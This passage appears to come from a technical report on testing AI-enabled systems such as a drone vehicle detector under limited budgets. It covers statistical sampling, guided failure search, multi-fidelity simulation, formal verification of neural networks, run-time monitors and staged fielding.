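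*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates two aims: estimating how likely rare behaviour is and exploring what it looks like. These aims compete for the same runs, and most test methods serve one much better than the other.

### One hundred tests, divided four ways

Suppose ordinary conditions make up 95% of use and the system fails in 0.1% of them. A thinly trained region makes up the other 5%, and the system fails there 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%. A team that doesn't know these rates has 100 tests:

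| Division of the tests | Ordinary conditions | Thin region | Expected failures | Standard error of the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to use | 95 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.74 percentage points |
| Lowest variance | 67 | 33 | 3.4 | 0.45 percentage points |
| Even | 50 | 50 | 5.1 | 0.47 percentage points |
| All in the thin region | 0 | 100 | 10 | No estimate |

If the team divides its tests proportionally, it has a 54% chance of seeing no failures. If it runs every test in the thin region, it can expect ten failures to study but learns nothing about the 95% of missions outside it.

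Statisticians call the two groups of conditions strata. The team estimates the failure rate in each stratum and adds the estimates together, weighted by use. The variance of the total is

Var = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

where Wₕ is the stratum's share of use, pₕ its failure rate and nₕ its number of tests. For a fixed total n, the variance is lowest when

nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ, with σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

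This is called Neyman allocation. Here Wσ is 0.95 × 0.032 = 0.030 for ordinary conditions and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 for the thin region, so ordinary conditions get two-thirds of the tests. They get that many despite their low failure rate because an error in their estimate changes the total nineteen times as much as an equal error in the thin region's estimate. A proportional division would need about 270 tests to reach the same precision.

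The division can also account for risk. If a failure in the thin region does ten times as much harm, the team multiplies that stratum's Wσ by ten, and the best division for estimating expected harm becomes 17 tests in ordinary conditions and 83 in the thin region. The method needs a share of use, a rough failure rate and a measure of harm for each stratum, and it produces a failure rate for each. It can miss failures concentrated in a small part of a stratum. If the system always fails in a pocket that makes up 1% of ordinary conditions, 67 random tests of those conditions have a 51% chance of missing it.

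The lowest variance isn't always the right target either. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers testers who check answers one by one until they can decide whether to accept a new version of a model. In this setting, Neyman allocation can assign too few checks to the prompts that most limit how fast evidence accumulates.

### Guessing the rates

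The formula requires the failure rates, which the team is trying to find out, but a rough guess is usually good enough. If the team guesses 1% for the thin region instead of 10%, it runs 14 tests there and the standard error rises only from 0.45 to 0.52 points. Dividing the tests evenly requires no guess and, in this example, does nearly as well as the best division.

One alternative is to run a pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes asking a language model each question a few times, estimating how much the results vary, and then using Neyman's formula to divide the remaining budget. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps revising the allocation as results arrive.

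A small pilot can mislead the team when failures are rare. Ten pilot tests in ordinary conditions have a 99% chance of showing no failures. If they show none, the estimated spread is zero, and the formula assigns no further tests to those conditions, which make up 95% of use. Testers should set a minimum for every stratum, or take their first guesses from earlier developmental tests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, get their guesses from a weaker model. It answers every question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers differ. They check the stronger model's answers at a higher rate in the groups with more disagreement. With 70 checked answers, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, and on average the method saved 22.9% of the checking budget.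 They add a large constant to each estimated spread, so the checking rate in one group can be at most about 1.7 times the rate in another, which keeps the method fairly close to proportional sampling.

Even cautious departures can backfire. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide which answers needed more human ratings. On one dataset, this cut squared error by 3% with one automatic judge and 7% with another, but the same principle did harm elsewhere.

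### Importance sampling

Strata are a blunt tool when conditions vary continuously. With importance sampling, testers instead draw conditions from a distribution q(x) that favours likely failures, although users will meet them with distribution p(x). They correct for the difference afterwards:

Estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose testers draw tests from the thin region with probability 33% instead of 5%. A failure there has a weight of 0.05/0.33 = 0.15, and a failure in ordinary conditions has a weight of 0.95/0.67 = 1.42. If they see three failures in 100 tests, all in the thin region, the raw rate is 3% but the corrected estimate is 3 × 0.15/100 = 0.45%.

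Testers can use the results of search-based testing to estimate how often a system will fail, but only if they know the probability with which they chose each condition, so that they can reweight the results. In most searches they don't know it, and the raw share of failing tests then measures how well the search worked rather than how often the system will fail.

The correction can also go badly wrong. If testers draw ordinary conditions only 1% of the time, a failure there has a weight of 95. Their single ordinary test will almost always pass, so the estimate will leave out ordinary failures. If that test fails, the estimate jumps by 95 percentage points. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the tests produce more failures than before. Testers usually guard against this by drawing a fixed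 share λ of the tests from p itself, which limits every weight to 1/λ.

#### Learning where a language model fails

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to three language models, all small by current standards. They tested the models on school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions that used different names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, for example, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

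The researchers found such values with the cross-entropy method. They drew versions at random, ran them, and calculated how common each value was among the failures. Then they moved each value's sampling probability a tenth of the way towards that share, and repeated the process for ten rounds. A value that starts in 10% of the tests but appears in 82% of failures would be in about 57% of the tests after ten rounds. Finally, they mixed in some draws from the original distribution and computed the weighted estimate.

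In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Kim and colleagues got that result with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when they took the majority answer of sixteen tries. With four tries on the same problem, the gain was only a factor of 1.06, because random slips hid the systematic failures. The gain was also close to 1 on a problem where failures were more spread out. The published gains use the settings that turned out best, and the estimates took between 1,000 and a million runs, so a team with a few hundred runs shouldn't expect to save as much.

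A learned q also has to match the system under test. When Liu and colleagues based importance weights on their weaker model, the results were no better than with uniform sampling. The weaker model was sometimes confident where the stronger one was unsure, and the few checks there received huge weights.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a separate q. They use the model's internal signals to periodically shift effort to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. For testers who want examples of failures rather than their probability, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few tries, and similarities between prompts, to rank prompts for further tries.

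### Searching for failures

#### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits systems that are expensive to run. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure, such as the share of frames in which the detector lost the truck. Testers run a few random tests and fit a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score at untried conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They run the next test where the prediction plus the uncertainty is highest, then refit the surrogate and repeat.

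Suppose the surrogate predicts that the detector will lose the truck in 30% of frames at dusk, give or take 5 points, and in 20% over snow, give or take 20 points. Adding the uncertainty to each prediction gives snow a score of 40 and dusk a score of 35, so the team tests snow next. Including the uncertainty prevents the search from settling on the first bad condition it finds.

The method returns the worst condition found and a surrogate that is accurate mainly around it, but fails when the surrogate can't learn the score. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, for a June 2026 conference) describes each driving scenario with 461 numbers. A Gaussian process, the traditional surrogate, predicted the results far worse than always guessing the average. A random forest, which averages many decision trees,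 explained 83% of the variation.

#### Searching for boundaries

A team that wants a map needs tests near the boundary between passing and failing. It starts with results on both sides, fits a model of the boundary, tests near the estimated boundary and refits the model. If the detector works at 3,600 metres and fails at 4,000, the next flight tests it at about 3,800. The result can give operators a rule to follow. But this search can miss a separate failure region, as can the method of Betti and colleagues.

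In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Chandar and colleagues compared two boundary searches with random testing and with a surrogate-assisted strategy. With the surrogate, testers accept its verdict unless its margin of error leaves doubt, and only then run the system, so they collect many more results in the same time. The researchers used each set of results to derive rules that predict failure. The 16 systems they tested were conventional rather than learned, and came from aircraft control and network management.

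| Strategy | Predicted failures that were real | Real failures that the rules predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 57% | 83% |
| Boundary search with regression trees | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary search with logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Surrogate-assisted testing | 72% | 88% |

Random testing performed respectably, so it may suit a team without the time to build a more elaborate strategy. But its accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, while the other three strategies kept improving.

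#### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures require a sequence of events. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the system's surroundings in a simulator, choosing at each step how another vehicle moves or how much noise reaches a sensor. Testers reward the algorithm for causing a failure and for using probable events to do so, usually measuring how probable the events are by the sum of their log probabilities.

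Suppose the algorithm finds two ways to make the vehicle detector lose a truck. In the first, the video link drops frames in five successive seconds, each with a probability of 1%, so the whole sequence has a one in 10 billion chance. In the second, the truck passes under a bridge (5%) and comes out behind a bus (10%), a one in 200 chance. The algorithm would rank the second failure higher because it is far more likely, and engineers should do the same.

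Testers need event probabilities and a simulator they can control at every step. The approach finds a probable path to failure, which engineers can replay, but doesn't estimate the failure rate. The algorithm may also keep finding small variations on the same path. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) places a 2018 version for automated cars among the methods that assume the simulator takes few resources to run and ignore the resources needed to create each test. The approach is therefore a poor fit for a few hundred resource-intensive runs, unless testers first search in a less demanding simulator.

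### How much better than random testing?

Several recent studies of automated driving compared guided search with random testing at the same budget. In *SafePlanner* (2026), guided search found ten distinct bugs in a car's planning software and was still finding them in the seventh hour, while random testing found four, none of them after the third hour. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) looked for near misses, then tried small variations around each one. This exposed 129% more failures than a random approach and did so 2.5 times faster.

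The evidence most relevant to a small budget comes from Osikowicz and colleagues, who allowed each method the equivalent of 100 full-quality simulations. They had simulated 100,000 scenarios beforehand, so they knew which was worst and could measure how close each method came to finding it. Averaged over the whole budget, their guided search came 36.7% closer than random testing. But when they paired the final results from 50 runs of each, guided search did better in only about 69% of pairs. A team that runs a guided search once could easily do worse than one that picks scenarios at random.

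Combining methods may help. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary to cause crashes and uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the starting positions. With 4,000 evaluations, the combination found up to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. It also did better than a version that chose starting positions at random.

The researchers in these studies tested search methods they had designed themselves, and they ran all the studies in simulators. Guided search probably does find more failures for the same money, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what testers count.

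#### Many copies of one failure

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, counted both failures and kinds of failure. They tested two automated driving systems in three scenarios, using a cheap simulator and a detailed one, and grouped similar failures by features such as speed and distance. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, followed by the share of all the groups that the method reached:

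| Method | Pedestrian crosses | Another car cuts in | Motorway lane change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap simulator only | 17; 23% | 0; 0% | 6; 22% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76; 60% | 129; 83% | 16; 77% |
| Detailed simulator with a surrogate | 164; 11% | 88; 17% | 37; 55% |
| SimFusion, which chooses between simulators | 247; 94% | 177; 100% | 44; 88% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the search with a surrogate found 164 failures and the search with the detailed simulator alone found 76, but the 164 belonged to far fewer groups, so engineers would have learned more from the 76. Jodat and colleagues similarly point out that small changes to a failing input often produce another failure with the same cause, so a count of failures can greatly exaggerate a method's value.

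#### What happens without a random share

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, show how a search can narrow over time. They tested software agents in three simulated tasks: a chase, a navigation exercise and a two-legged walk over rough ground. A surrogate model trained on other agents predicted which starting states would lead to failure. The researchers drew starting states at random from ordinary use in a share ε of the tests, and from those the surrogate had flagged in the rest. They retrained the surrogate on the results as they went.

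After 150,000 tests with ε at 20%, the surrogate's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks risky states, had risen from 0.08 to 0.16 in the chase, from 0.12 to 0.59 in navigation and from 0.18 to 0.27 in walking. With ε at zero, the share of failing states that the surrogate flagged fell from 56% to 10% in the chase and from 41% to 4% in walking, but did not collapse in navigation. In the chase and walking, the testers would have seen the failure rate in their tests rise while the surrogate came to miss most of the ways the agents could fail.

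A larger random share protected against this but reduced efficiency. At 50%, the surrogate still flagged 42% of failing states in the chase, but only 15% of the states it flagged were real failures, compared with 35% with no random share.

Yang and colleagues also propose a mode for limited budgets. It combines three existing surrogates and adjusts only how much each one counts, using importance weights to correct for the biased choice of tests. With 10,000 tests, it raised average precision to 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22, compared with 0.10, 0.21 and 0.21 for full retraining. But one of the three surrogates came from the agent under test and scored 0.15, 0.67 and 0.21 on its own, so the method mostly had to identify the best surrogate. A team testing a new system wouldn't have that surrogate, and 10,000 tests is a large budget for many teams.

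### Simulators of differing cost

Most programmes can test at several levels of realism, from stored footage to live flights. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that results from contractors, developmental testers and operational testers are hard to combine because these groups work at different levels and for different purposes. *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Seif, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from later that year, proposes a way to choose the next test.

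Testers start with a probability P that the system meets a requirement, and measure their uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

H is 1 when P is 50% and 0 when P is 0% or 100%. At each step they choose a simulator by weighing the expected fall in H against the cost, then run the test and update P by Bayes' rule. They stop when H is below 0.01, meaning P is above 99.9% or below 0.1%. This cut the cost of testing by 41% for a vehicle detector in a simulated roundabout, with requirements such as working in rain and with a quarter of the view blocked.

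That final certainty is only as reliable as the assumptions about the simulators. Suppose testers begin at 50% and believe that a cheap simulator gives the right verdict 80% of the time. One pass raises P to 80%, two raise it to 94%, and six are enough to stop. But if the simulator renders rain badly, it makes the same mistake in every run. Six passes then provide little more evidence than one, and Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer unless testers model the shared error. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) notes that the assumed costs of the simulators also directly affect which one the algorithm chooses, yet earlier work set them by hand.

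Sorokin and colleagues take a simpler approach. They run several hundred scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict whether the two will agree. During the search, they run a scenario in the less detailed simulator if the classifier is at least 80% confident of agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise. Across the three scenarios, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time.

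Most of that gain came from using both simulators rather than from the classifier. When the researchers chose between the simulators at random, the lane-change search found about 36 failures, compared with 44 with the classifier and 16 with the detailed simulator alone. For the pedestrian scenario, collecting the paired runs to train the classifier took 7.4 hours, which the researchers spread over six searches. A team that searched only once would have spent about 152 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone.

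### Failures that may not be real

The same study gives good reason to be sceptical of simulation. The two simulators' results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because the system passed in both. At most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other. Passes in the less detailed simulator were unreliable too. When Sorokin and colleagues reran some of those scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test.

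Reducing realism can be much less harmful. Osikowicz and colleagues kept one simulator and lowered only the number of frames it calculated per second. In 92.5% of scenarios, the driving score changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sorokin's simpler simulators also replaced sensor data with perfect information and simplified the physics of the car, so their lower agreement with the detailed ones isn't surprising. Both studies treated the most realistic simulation as the truth, and neither checked it against a real road.

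A simulated failure can also be real but unimportant. Jodat and colleagues tested an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. One of their rules predicted failure when the pilot held the nose down with little throttle, but no autopilot could have climbed under those conditions. Using the aircraft's handbook, they traced 47 of the 56 rules for the autopilot to conditions like this and couldn't settle the other nine. Reporting every failing run would have made the autopilot look far worse than it was.

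Testers shouldn't simply delete such failures, though. The researchers note that the nose-down rule could become a safeguard against pilot error. Testers should check each kind of failure with someone who knows the operation, then reproduce the important ones live.

### A plan for 300 runs

Suppose the vehicle detector's testers can afford 270 runs in a detailed simulator and 30 live flights, and also have a cheap simulator whose runs cost almost nothing. No experiment has established the best division, and a team that mainly wants failures to fix should move runs from the third step to the fourth. This is a reasonable place to start:

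1. Rank the factors before running anything. Put those that affect the most missions, have the thinnest training data or could cause the most harm at the top. Write down what counts as a failure and what failure rate the owners will accept.

2. Screen cheaply, with 40 detailed runs that cover every pair of factor values. Run the same 40 in the cheap simulator to see how often the verdicts match. If they match well on failures as well as passes, use the cheap simulator to look for promising conditions. Factors that seem to make no difference can drop out of the search, but testers should keep varying them at random in case the screen missed something.

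3. Reserve 100 runs for a representative sample. Draw the conditions from the operational profile now, hide them from the developers, and run them on the version that will enter service. If all 100 pass, the zero-failure bound is about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% would take nearly the whole budget, and an owner who requires that should find out now rather than after the search.

4. Search the thin and edge regions with 90 runs. Draw half at random within those regions and let a search choose the rest, starting from near misses in the cheap simulator. After three failures of the same kind, look elsewhere. The random half can also improve the overall estimate, provided that nobody changes the system in between. With the rates in the earlier example, adding 45 random tests in the thin region to the representative 100 halves the standard error, from 0.74 to 0.37 percentage points. The runs chosen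 by the search stay out of that calculation unless testers know the probability of each choice.

5. Spend 40 runs around the four most serious failures, ten on each. Repeat the identical conditions five times, then change one factor at a time in the other five. The results will suggest whether each failure is intermittent, isolated or part of a region. If it is part of a region, the team can start looking for the boundary.

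6. Confirm live with the last 30 runs. Use 20 to reproduce failures from as many different groups as possible, and the other ten on conditions that the simulator passed. If the simulator wrongly passes one condition in five, those ten flights have an 89% chance of exposing at least one such mistake. If most of the simulated failures don't recur in the air, the team should repair the simulator before it pays for more simulated runs.

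## What can stand in for tests that are never run

Even after 300 well-chosen runs, the vehicle detector's owners will have tried almost none of its 16.8 million combinations of conditions. For the rest, they can ask for a mathematical proof, forbid use where they have no evidence, add a simple backup that takes over when the model looks unreliable, or field the system gradually and monitor it. Each of these can replace some tests, though several also create new things to test.

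### Proving a property for every input

In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to show that a system has some property for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody will ever run. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition for a neural network Φ. Given a set X of inputs and a set S of unacceptable outputs, a solver must show that

Φ(x) is not in S, for every x in X

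A very small network is enough to see how this works. Suppose it takes the haze h and the brightness b, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the confidence c that a truck is present. It has two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, h − b)

n₂ = max(0, h + b − 1)

c = 1 − 0.3n₁ − 0.3n₂

Thick haze in poor light activates n₁, and thick haze in bright light activates n₂. The network reports the truck if c is above 0.5, and its owners want to know whether it reports the truck at every level of haze and brightness.

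The simplest method is to compute the range of values each neuron can take, and from those the range of the network's output. Since h − b lies between −1 and 1, n₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does n₂. The confidence is therefore at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. That bound is below the threshold, but the network may never go that low, so the method doesn't show whether the confidence can fall below the threshold. The calculation assumed that both neurons can reach 1 together, whereas n₁ reaches 1 only in darkness and n₂ only in full light.

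The solver can split the region and try again. If b is at most 0.5, then n₂ is at most 0.5, so c is at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.55. If b is at least 0.5, then n₁ is at most 0.5, and c is again at least 0.55. The two halves cover the whole region, so the network always reports the truck there.

Better solvers keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

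n₁ + n₂ ≤ (h − b + 1)/2 + (h + b)/2 = h + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

Brightness cancels out, and c is at least 0.55 without any splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools combine linear bounds like these with splitting.

No amount of sampling gives this kind of assurance. A solver that ran to completion would either find a small hole in the detection rate, like the disc that nine tests missed, or prove that there wasn't one. But it could take too long to finish, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For large networks, engineers usually accept solvers that never prove anything false but often fail to prove things that are true.

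### Aircraft that avoid each other

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposal to replace the tables with 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes.

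Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and researchers specified ten properties the networks should have. One is that the network must command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but whether a collision happens depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft moves in between. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) accounted for that motion and verified the safety of two simplified systems, including VerticalCAS, the system in the German coverage study. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) extended the analysis of vertical avoidance to flights of unlimited length.

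Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove ACAS Xu safe and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of cases, so they could work backwards from every possible collision to see whether any normal starting position led to it.

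Bak and Tran found collisions within a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path. They point out that a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

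For comparison, they also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the two aircraft began at different altitudes, the batches averaged 0.07 collisions, so at least 93 of them found none. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, random testing found about 17 collisions per batch, but none with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

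Bak and Tran eventually got a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version. Rounding gets around the problem of size by turning a network into a large lookup table whose entries engineers can run, but it works only when there are few inputs.

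### What solvers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. Some of the 2026 tasks show how the size of the network and the strength of the property vary:

| Network | Parameters | What a proof would establish |
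| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The right kind of advice throughout a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | The same label if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label if certain pixels change slightly, from one pixel to all 150,528 |

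The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by AI and gave no wrong answers.

Other tools did give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one such result. So a buyer should ask which solver produced a proof and whether a second one agrees. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require solvers to output proofs that other software can check.

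Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it has drawbacks. One classifier trained this way labelled 57% of small test pictures correctly, and the solver α,β-CROWN could guarantee the correct label under slight pixel changes for only 35%. On another such network, the solver ran out of time on 14% of the pictures, even with 1,000 seconds per picture.

Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every text up to the chosen length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten fragments long. Examining the model's internals avoids having to try every text, but so far this works only for parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for the attention mechanism in the first two layers of GPT-2,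 a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

### A proof covers only what someone can write down

Proofs are also limited by what engineers can specify, and faster solvers would not change that. Engineers can define a collision in terms of distance and time, but nobody has a formula for which pictures contain a truck. In many of the competition's tasks, the solver therefore starts from a picture that people have already labelled and checks whether tiny changes to its pixels alter the result.

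The task most similar to the vehicle detector's uses a simplified object detector and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The solver must show that at least one box still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. For the vehicle detector, a proof like this would rule out misses caused by slight sensor noise in a single frame. It would not cover snow, which changes many pixels by a lot.

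One workaround is to generate the images with another network. In a task about cars, a generator takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The solver then has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and can try to prove that the estimate is always close to the true distance. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include what a real camera records on a wet evening.

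Behaviour is hard to specify too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that should avoid objects while picking up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with "the arm shall grasp the tool". Engineers could list the objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might end up on the workbench. Even if a solver proved that the arm obeys the list, the arm could still hit something that isn't on it, such as someone's hand.

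### Permitting use only where there is evidence

Owners can also shrink the operational envelope to the conditions the tests covered. If a detector was tested only on daytime video of desert, they can limit it to such video and have analysts watch the rest unaided. This works for any model, takes effect immediately and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Barring a system from some conditions makes it less useful. In the earlier example, the unit flew 10,000 missions a year, 2,600 of them in thinly trained conditions. Banning the detector from those missions would cut its expected failures from 408 to 148 a year, but the unit would have to do without it on about a quarter of its missions, including the whole dusk route. If unaided analysts miss trucks on 15% of those missions, compared with 10% for the detector, the unit's total failures would rise by 130 a year. Owners should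 compare the detector's performance with that of its replacement, which may also be untested.

The ACAS Xu proof is an extreme case. The restriction that made it possible excludes most of the aircraft the system was for, because few uncrewed aircraft fly as fast as a thousand feet per second (about 680 miles per hour).

There will also be pressure to make exceptions. The Department of Defense describes a system that commanders badly want for a coming operation, where it could save lives. The system has not been tested in some of the conditions they expect, and it has already misbehaved several times. The Department asks whether they can ethically use it but does not answer.

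A restriction also requires a person or a device to detect when conditions are no longer permitted. A clock and an altimeter can be used to enforce limits on time and height, but no instrument measures "forest" or "trucks under netting". Developers could train another model to recognise them, but testers would then have to find out where that model fails.

Even a good recogniser can raise mostly false alarms when the forbidden conditions are rare. Suppose the owners ban only the 100 missions a year over snow at dusk, and the recogniser catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It then stops 95 missions correctly and 495 by mistake. With more than four out of five alarms false, crews will probably start to override it.

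### Monitors and fallbacks

Some systems can't simply stop when conditions change. A drone can send its video to an analyst instead of the detector, but a car that runs into fog on a motorway still needs something to control it. Run-time assurance pairs the learned model with a simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. A monitor tracks the system as it runs and switches control between the two.

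In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests that the monitor might check whether the system's current state was rare in training, whether the input or the model's output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. Any of these could be a reason to switch.

ASTM's F3269-21 standard divides such a system into parts that include a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and uses ground collision avoidance as its example. Suppose a drone flown by a learned controller is descending at 50 metres per second, and the recovery controller can accelerate it upwards at 10 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres, and a one-second delay in switching adds about 50. If the monitor switches to the recovery controller at a height of 175 metres plus a margin, the drone should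 stay clear of the ground whatever made the learned controller dive.

This can save a great deal of testing, because testers have to show that the height reading is right, the switch works in time and the drone can pull up, rather than search millions of combinations for one that causes a dive. But the argument covers only collisions with the ground. The drone could still fly to the wrong valley, or reach the right valley and miss every truck there.

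Height is also unusually easy to monitor. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) covers a harder case, a network that uses a camera to guide an uncrewed aircraft down the middle of a runway. The monitor there has to check whether the network is processing the image correctly, and no single measurement is enough to show this.

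The Department of Defense warns that combining an AI controller with a backup introduces failure modes that neither controller has alone. Testers must check that the monitor recognises unreliable output in real time, that switching in both directions is smooth, and that the backup can do the job when it takes over. If the backup is a person, they must also consider attention and fatigue. An analyst who has seen nothing go wrong for four hours may need time to work out what the detector was doing.

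They also need to know whether the model and the monitor fail together. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on one mission in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through on one mission in 100,000. If the same fog causes both failures, the rate could be close to one in 1,000, which is the rate without a monitor.

A monitor's rules can themselves cause harm. "Never cross a double line" is easy to state and easy to check, but a car that obeys it without exception will hit a lorry stopped in its lane, even if the other lane is empty and there is time to swerve. Engineers can add an exception for emergencies, but then the monitor has to recognise an emergency and judge whether the other lane is clear, which is the kind of task that required a learned model to begin with. The Department of Defense calls it a significant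 challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

### Learning from use

In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after their owners accept them, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends recording performance in service, collecting reports from users, running regular exercises in difficult conditions, and using red teams, who deliberately try to make the system fail.

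Operational use reveals things that a test plan tends to leave out. The unit learns how often it actually flies at dusk, which corrects the operational profile. It also finds that dirt builds up on the lens. Analysts who trust the detector may stop looking at the parts of the picture where it has drawn no boxes, which testers are unlikely to see in a short trial with people who know they are being watched.

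Conditions also change, for example when smugglers buy netting or the unit moves to a forest. Engineers can check for this drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, though the Department of Defense notes that the system may need extra instruments that no single mission requires.

Staged fielding limits the damage a fault can do before people discover it. Suppose the detector has an undiscovered fault that ruins one mission in 100. If the whole unit adopts the detector at once, the fault will ruin about 100 missions in the first year. If the owners stop to review the results after 300 missions, they can expect three ruined missions by then, with a 95% chance of at least one.

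People could still be hurt in those three missions. Unlike on a test range, where the trucks belong to the testers, a truck that the detector misses in service may reach a checkpoint and hurt bystanders who never agreed to take part in a trial. Running the detector silently at first can reduce this risk, by recording what it would have reported while analysts work as before. This exposes nobody to its mistakes, but it can't show how analysts behave once they rely on it. For a weapon that might attack the wrong target, even one failure in service may be too many.

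Monitoring also needs an oracle. Analysts notice when the detector draws a box around a rock, but not when they and the detector both miss a truck. User complaints will therefore make false alarms look more important than misses. To measure misses, the unit has to pick some of its video at random and have people review all of that sample without the detector's boxes.

Finding a fault helps only if somebody can fix it. A Pentagon directive requires a review before an autonomous weapon is fielded, to confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

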